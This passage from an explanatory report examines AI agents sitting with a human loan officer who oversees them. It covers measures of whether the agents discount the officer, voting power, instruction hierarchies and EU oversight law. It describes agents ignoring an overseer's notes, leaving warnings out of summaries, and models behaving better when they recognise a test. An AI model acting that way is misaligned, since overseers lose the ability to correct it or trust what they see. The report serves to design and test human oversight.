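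Adoption is a better measure of acceptance than replies are, since an agent can reply to a point without accepting it. Chen and colleagues measured adoption by how much more a player's new description resembled the partner's than the player's old one did. The bank could also compare the share of reasons in the panel's final report that first appeared in the officer's notes with the officer's share of all the reasons raised. It should count ideas as well as words, since the agents might use the officer's phrases but drop the argument.

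None of these measures can separate bias from a fair judgment that the officer's points were weak. But they are easy enough to collect for every loan, and the bank can use low scores to choose which discussions to replay.

### Position, stated trust and test awareness

The order of the notes can distort any of these tests. Across 27 sets of choices between human and AI descriptions, Żatuchin found that models chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time. Testing each pair in both orders balances this out but hides part of any real preference. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over human ones 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time among products for which it chose the same text in both orders. Researchers should therefore record each note's position in every trial. The officer reads more slowly than the agents and so may usually post last, and Feng and colleagues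 found a larger penalty when the human's prediction came second.

Asking agents whom they trust can't replace measuring what they do, because the two can differ. Bo and colleagues found that older models showed one bias in their ratings and the opposite bias in their bets. Feng and colleagues also found a mismatch. When both sources had small errors, GPT-4 gave lower trust scores to sources labeled human or machine learning than to unlabeled ones, but only the human label reduced the weight it actually gave a source.

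An agent's written reasons may not help much in measuring discounting either. Batra and colleagues studied agents that changed their answers after reading their peers' messages. They made the agents answer before writing any reasoning, and in one model, 65% already gave the answer they would later argue for. An agent may therefore decide to reject a human's advice before it explains why the human was wrong.

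A model that recognizes a test may also treat the human better than it would in ordinary work. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report that the most advanced models can often tell when they are being evaluated, and provide a way to measure how recognizable a test is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. It also cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would, so recognition doesn't always ruin a result. Replays of the bank's discussions should be harder to recognize than an invented puzzle, because they are real work apart from one label.

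Replays also avoid scripted humans, such as the invented experts and friends in Bajaj and Tiganj's prompts. A real officer's notes contain local details and half-finished sentences that a script leaves out. But replays give researchers less control, because no two real notes are alike.

### Why more models help more than more trials

A study that tests only a few language models may provide little evidence about language models in general, even if it runs thousands of trials. Żatuchin shows this with a power analysis, which calculates how likely a study is to detect a real effect. In this analysis, the effect is a model's five-point preference for its own text when every model judges every model's writing.

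| Models | Trials per pair of writer and judge | Total trials | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 5,000 | 66% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 81% |
| 5 | 3,000 | 75,000 | 85% |
| 8 | 200 | 12,800 | 86% |
| 10 | 200 | 20,000 | 92% |

Adding three models does slightly more than multiplying the trials by fifteen. The reason lies in the standard error, the typical distance between a study's estimate and the truth:

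standard error = √[(*s*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) / (*k* − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of trials per pair, *k* is the number of models, *p* is how often judges choose the AI's text, and *s* is how much the results vary between pairs beyond the chance variation in individual trials. Adding models shrinks the whole expression, but adding trials shrinks only the part that contains *n*. With Żatuchin's values (*s* = 0.037 and *p* = 0.7), the standard error for five models is 2.5 percentage points at 200 trials and 1.9 at 3,000, and an unlimited number of trials would barely reduce it further.

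Researchers who treat every choice as separate evidence can find effects that aren't there. When Żatuchin did this with all 21,828 choices in the data of Laurito and colleagues, it seemed that chance would produce the models' preference for their own text only about once in 10,000 tries. With a permutation test that compares whole models, the estimate was about once in seven.

Label tests have the same problem, because models differ in how they react to the word "human". Even twelve models may be too few to detect a small effect. In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, ten of twelve models followed a wrong majority more often when it came from their own model family, but the average increase was not statistically significant.

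If all the bank's agents run on one model, it only needs to test that model. The test should still cover many different loan applications and several wordings of each label, since 3,000 reruns of a single application would mostly show how the agents treat that application.

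## What does this mean for a human who sits in the group as overseer?

If the bank's tests show that its agents discount the loan officer, the damage depends on how much power the officer has. An overseer might have only the right to comment, or might have the final say on every loan.

### Voice, vote, veto and final decision

In the weakest role, the officer can post notes but only the four agents vote, so the officer's influence depends on how much weight the agents give those notes. Discounting does the most damage in this role, because the officer has no effect on the panel's decision if the agents ignore the notes.

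A vote is safer, since it counts the same whatever the agents think of the person casting it. But the officer still needs two of the four agents for a majority, and they are harder to persuade if they discount what the officer says.

An officer with a veto can block a loan that all four agents want to approve, but can't approve one they want to reject. An officer who makes the final decision can do both, and the agents only advise. With either power, the officer doesn't need the agents to agree, so it matters much less if they discount the officer's opinion.

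The agents can still influence what that officer sees. If they summarize each file, an agent that gave little weight to a warning about the applicant's largest customer may leave it out, and the officer may never learn of it despite holding the veto. Agents that choose which loans to send to a person have even more control.

When an officer votes alongside four agents, the officer's vote decides a loan only if the agents split evenly. If each agent's vote is an independent coin toss, six of the sixteen possible outcomes are even splits, so the officer's vote decides 37.5% of loans. Now suppose the agents all vote the same way on 80% of loans and toss independent coins on the rest. The officer's vote then decides 37.5% of the remaining 20%, or 7.5% of all loans, even if the agents have no bias against the officer.

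| The officer's seat | Can change the result if agents vote independently | Can change the result if agents vote as one 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Voice only | Depends on the agents | Depends on the agents |
| One vote in five | 37.5% | 7.5% |
| One vote and a veto on approvals | 68.8% | 53.8% |
| Final decision | 100% | 100% |

The veto figures are based on two assumptions: a loan needs three of the five votes as well as the officer's consent, and the agents approve half of the loans on which they vote unanimously. Under the first assumption, the officer can change the result whenever at least two agents favor approval.

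The officer's vote formally counts as much as any agent's. When the agents all vote the same way, none of them could change the result by switching sides alone, but they always get the result they voted for, while the officer often doesn't. If the officer's votes are also coin tosses, the officer is on the winning side 54% of the time and each agent 94%.

Real votes aren't random, and if each of the four agents independently had a 90% chance of approving a sound loan, they would split evenly and leave the decision to the human on only about 5% of sound loans. The human's vote therefore matters mainly on close calls and gives almost no protection against a mistake the agents share. Discussion can make agents even more alike, as it did in the debates run by Batra and colleagues.

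### Whose instructions do the agents follow?

A veto built into the bank's software works whether or not the agents respect the officer. Requests such as "wait until I've called the customer" need the agents' cooperation. Whether an agent should obey such a request depends partly on rules set by the model's developer.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave and ranks the instructions they receive. OpenAI's fixed rules rank highest, followed by its adjustable system-level rules. Instructions from the developer, here the bank that built the application, rank third, and the user's instructions rank fourth. Defaults that context can override rank last. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls this framework the "Chain of Command".

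Material such as quoted text, attached files and the output of software tools has no authority by default. A model may use it as information but shouldn't follow instructions in it unless someone with authority has delegated authority to that material.

The officer's authority therefore depends on how the bank's software delivers the notes. If the officer types into the conversation as a user, a request to wait carries a user's authority, which is below the bank's but above that of another agent's quoted note. If the software pastes in all five reviewers' notes as quoted text, the officer's request has no more authority than an agent's. The spec has no message role for a human colleague who is neither the developer nor the user (its roles are system, developer, user, assistant and tool).

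The bank can fix this by adding a sentence to its own instructions, such as "pause whenever Reviewer 5 asks you to". It can also limit what it delegates. For example, it could let the officer pause a decision without letting the officer change its lending limits. One of the spec's examples has a similar limit. A shop tells a model to adapt its style to a customer's quoted preferences but to ignore anything that would affect substance, so the model should adopt the customer's preferred thank-you message but refuse the free shipping that the same text demands.

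Models may sometimes infer such authority without being told about it. For example, a coding assistant should normally follow the instructions in a project's README file, because the user presumably wants it to. An agent might reason similarly about an officer on a loan panel, but the bank shouldn't rely on that inference to make the agent obey a request to stop.

Authority is also different from credibility. An agent can obey the officer's request to wait while believing that the loan is sound, or find the officer's warning convincing without having any duty to obey. Treating the officer's note as information is no reason to discount it, since the same rule applies to quoted notes from AIs.

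The spec also requires agents to work within an agreed scope, which defines what they may do and when they must pause for approval. If an agent delegates work, it must make sure its sub-agents respect requests to stop. Only the original user or developer can approve a change to the scope, so an officer who is neither couldn't give the agents permission to exceed it.

These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026, and neither summary mentions a change to the chain of command. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the spec, so the bank should test whether its agents stop when the officer asks.

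Anthropic ranks the values it wants its Claude models to have. According to a commentary in Lawfare, the highest priority is to be "broadly safe", which means not undermining appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI. Being helpful to operators and users comes fourth. This ranking should favor an officer whose job is to oversee the agents. It less clearly covers an officer who only reviews loans alongside them, because the top priority concerns oversight of AI, not of lending. A bank that wants its officer to have this protection should therefore describe the officer's role as overseeing the agents.

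### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Systems used to evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the leasing-industry association Leaseurope. A panel that judged loan applications from individuals would probably qualify, while one that lent only to companies might not.

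The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply such a system in a form that lets overseers understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output "in any particular situation", and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves some room for judgment.

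The officer could not override the agents with only a right to speak or one vote in five. A veto would let the officer block approvals, but reversing a rejection requires the power to make the final decision. The bank could also give these powers to someone outside the panel, in which case the officer on the panel would be a reviewer, not the overseer described in Article 14.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organization that uses the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, while banks keep them as part of their records under financial services law. If the logs include the group's discussions, they could provide the record needed to test whether the agents discount humans.

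Article 14 adds a requirement for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in camera footage, that doesn't apply to lending. The user of the system can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. It has no matching provision about AI systems that give people too little weight. A loan panel with a working override and stop button could apparently meet the article's requirements for those controls even if its agents ignored every note the officer wrote.

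None of these rules apply to high-risk systems yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists start dates of December 2, 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the original date as August 2, 2026. The amendment that delayed it took effect on July 27, 2026.

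### When the officer defers to the agents

A strong seat can also fail because the officer trusts the agents too much. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias produces. An error of commission is following bad advice, as when the officer approves a bad loan because four agents recommend it. An error of omission is missing a problem that the system didn't flag, as when the officer never asks about the largest customer because no agent mentioned it.

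The errors can be large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

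| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. A loan officer affected to the same degree would veto fewer than half of the bad loans that the agents recommended. We can't apply these figures directly to lending, however, because the advice the radiologists received was simulated and came from a single system that didn't discuss its suggestions.

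Other medical research has similar findings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which incorrect AI advice made diagnoses significantly less accurate than with no advice. The review also reports that juniors and non-specialists agree with incorrect AI output more often, and that people defer to AI more when a result is hard to check. The loan officer may find a long analysis hard to check when four agents post it in the time it takes to read one page.

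Professionals don't always defer to AI, though. The European Commission (2025) reports an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. They were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. An earlier summary by the European Commission (2024), which puts the number of participants at 1,400, reports that they "largely ignored AI advice". The problem may therefore have been less automation bias, or trusting the AI too much, than a failure to distinguish good advice from bad.

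People in the tangram experiment by Chen and colleagues were also generally less willing to adopt a description they thought came from an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. An officer who has to explain bad loans to the bank's auditors might therefore behave differently from a laboratory volunteer.

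*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) notes that people can become complacent and rely too much on an algorithm even when the decision is officially theirs. Oversight itself may make this worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that tedious checking and more output than a person can absorb wear down the abilities needed to oversee agents.

### Remedies

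Asking everyone for a judgment before the discussion starts has some of the best support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on an AI's advice if they have to decide before seeing it. On the panel, this step would remove the agents' speed advantage, since nobody could start arguing until the officer had finished reading. It would also give the bank the first estimates it needs to calculate the weight of advice.

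The effect on agents is less certain. An agent that can see its own first answer may be harder to sway, as one model was in Ni and Zou's study. That helps if the agent initially agreed with the officer but hurts if it started with a mistake. Written reasoning made the models in Qu and colleagues' experiment stick to their errors, so the bank might do better to collect only a vote from each agent at this stage and their arguments later. Neither experiment tested that arrangement.

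Another option is to require the agents to answer each of the officer's objections before they vote, though they could still dismiss an objection in their answer. In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, a facilitator got groups to share more facts, but the groups' decisions did not improve.

A required answer could even persuade the officer to drop a correct objection. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't make decisions more accurate than showing only the AI's answer and its confidence. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* shows that explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. The agents should therefore have to point to something the officer can check quickly.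 "The applicant has a diversified revenue base" is a poor answer, while "page 12 lists a signed contract with a second large customer" is a good one.

The bank could also limit the number of agents. In the tangram experiment, people had more influence on the group's language when there were few agents. But removing agents barely increases the officer's influence if the remaining ones still agree with each other. With two agents instead of four, the officer would decide 50% of loans if the agents voted independently. If the agents voted as a bloc 80% of the time and independently otherwise, the officer would decide only 10%, compared with 7.5% with four agents.

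Making the agents less alike would help more. If the four agents voted identically on 40% of loans instead of 80%, the officer's share would rise to 22.5%. Using models from several companies might achieve some of this, although they can share preferences and errors. Alternatively, the bank could give the four agents a single joint vote and add a second officer. If these three votes were independent coin tosses, each officer would decide half of the loans. This would cost more, and the second officer would add little unless the two judged separately.

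Reserved powers are the most direct protection against discounting, because they work regardless of what the agents think of the officer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes "action gating", in which an agent needs explicit verification before a consequential step, and "bounded autonomy", which limits what it can do without approval. A gate can also present several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. The officer might choose between approving the full loan, approving a smaller one and waiting for more information.

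The effect of these powers still depends on how the officer uses them. OpenAI warns in its spec that asking for confirmation of trivial actions could get people used to confirming everything. The bank should therefore require approval only where it matters, perhaps for large loans and any loan the officer objected to in the first round. A fixed rule is safer than letting the agents decide what the officer sees. Also sending the officer a few randomly chosen loans would reveal problems that the rule misses.

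A veto on approvals also does nothing for an applicant whom the agents wrongly reject. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* argues that research on oversight focuses on the professional who uses the AI and neglects the person whom the decision affects. That person also needs a chance to understand and question the decision. The bank could let rejected applicants ask for a review and let the officer reopen their cases.

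The bank could check whether the officer is using these powers well by occasionally including old applications whose outcomes it already knows. It should count the good loans the officer blocks as well as the bad ones, because an officer who vetoed everything would catch every bad loan but would be useless as an overseer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* makes the same point about tests of people who work with AI, and adds that people must know which decisions are theirs to make. The bank should therefore tell the officer in advance which loans need the officer's own decision, so that nobody assumes the agents have already dealt with them.

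### Should the agents know who is human?

Hiding the officer's identity would remove any bias caused by the word "human". Hiding group names or personas largely removed the agents' favoritism in the experiments by Lee and by Lei and colleagues. The officer's writing style could still reveal that the officer wrote the note, or lead the agents to discount it. Hiding the officer's identity could also remove an advantage, because the models tested by Bajaj and Tiganj gave human experts far more weight than other language models.

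If reviewers are anonymous, an agent also can't follow the overseer's request to stop, because it doesn't know which reviewer is the overseer. But labeling a note "human overseer" isn't secure, because another agent could type the same words. In OpenAI's message format, the application, not the model, sets each message's role, so the bank's software can check the officer's login and give a genuine request the proper authority.

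This suggests separating the officer's evidence from the officer's commands. In the discussion, the officer could appear as "Reviewer 5", with a track record shown in the same format as everyone else's. A request to pause or a veto would arrive through a separate channel that only the officer can use. The agents could then judge the warning about the largest customer without knowing that a person wrote it, and still know that a request to stop came from the officer.

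The evidence for this arrangement is indirect, since it combines findings from separate experiments with a feature of one company's message format. An agent that sees a veto arrive just after Reviewer 5 objects could also guess that both came from the same person. The veto would still hold, but the officer's later notes would no longer be anonymous.
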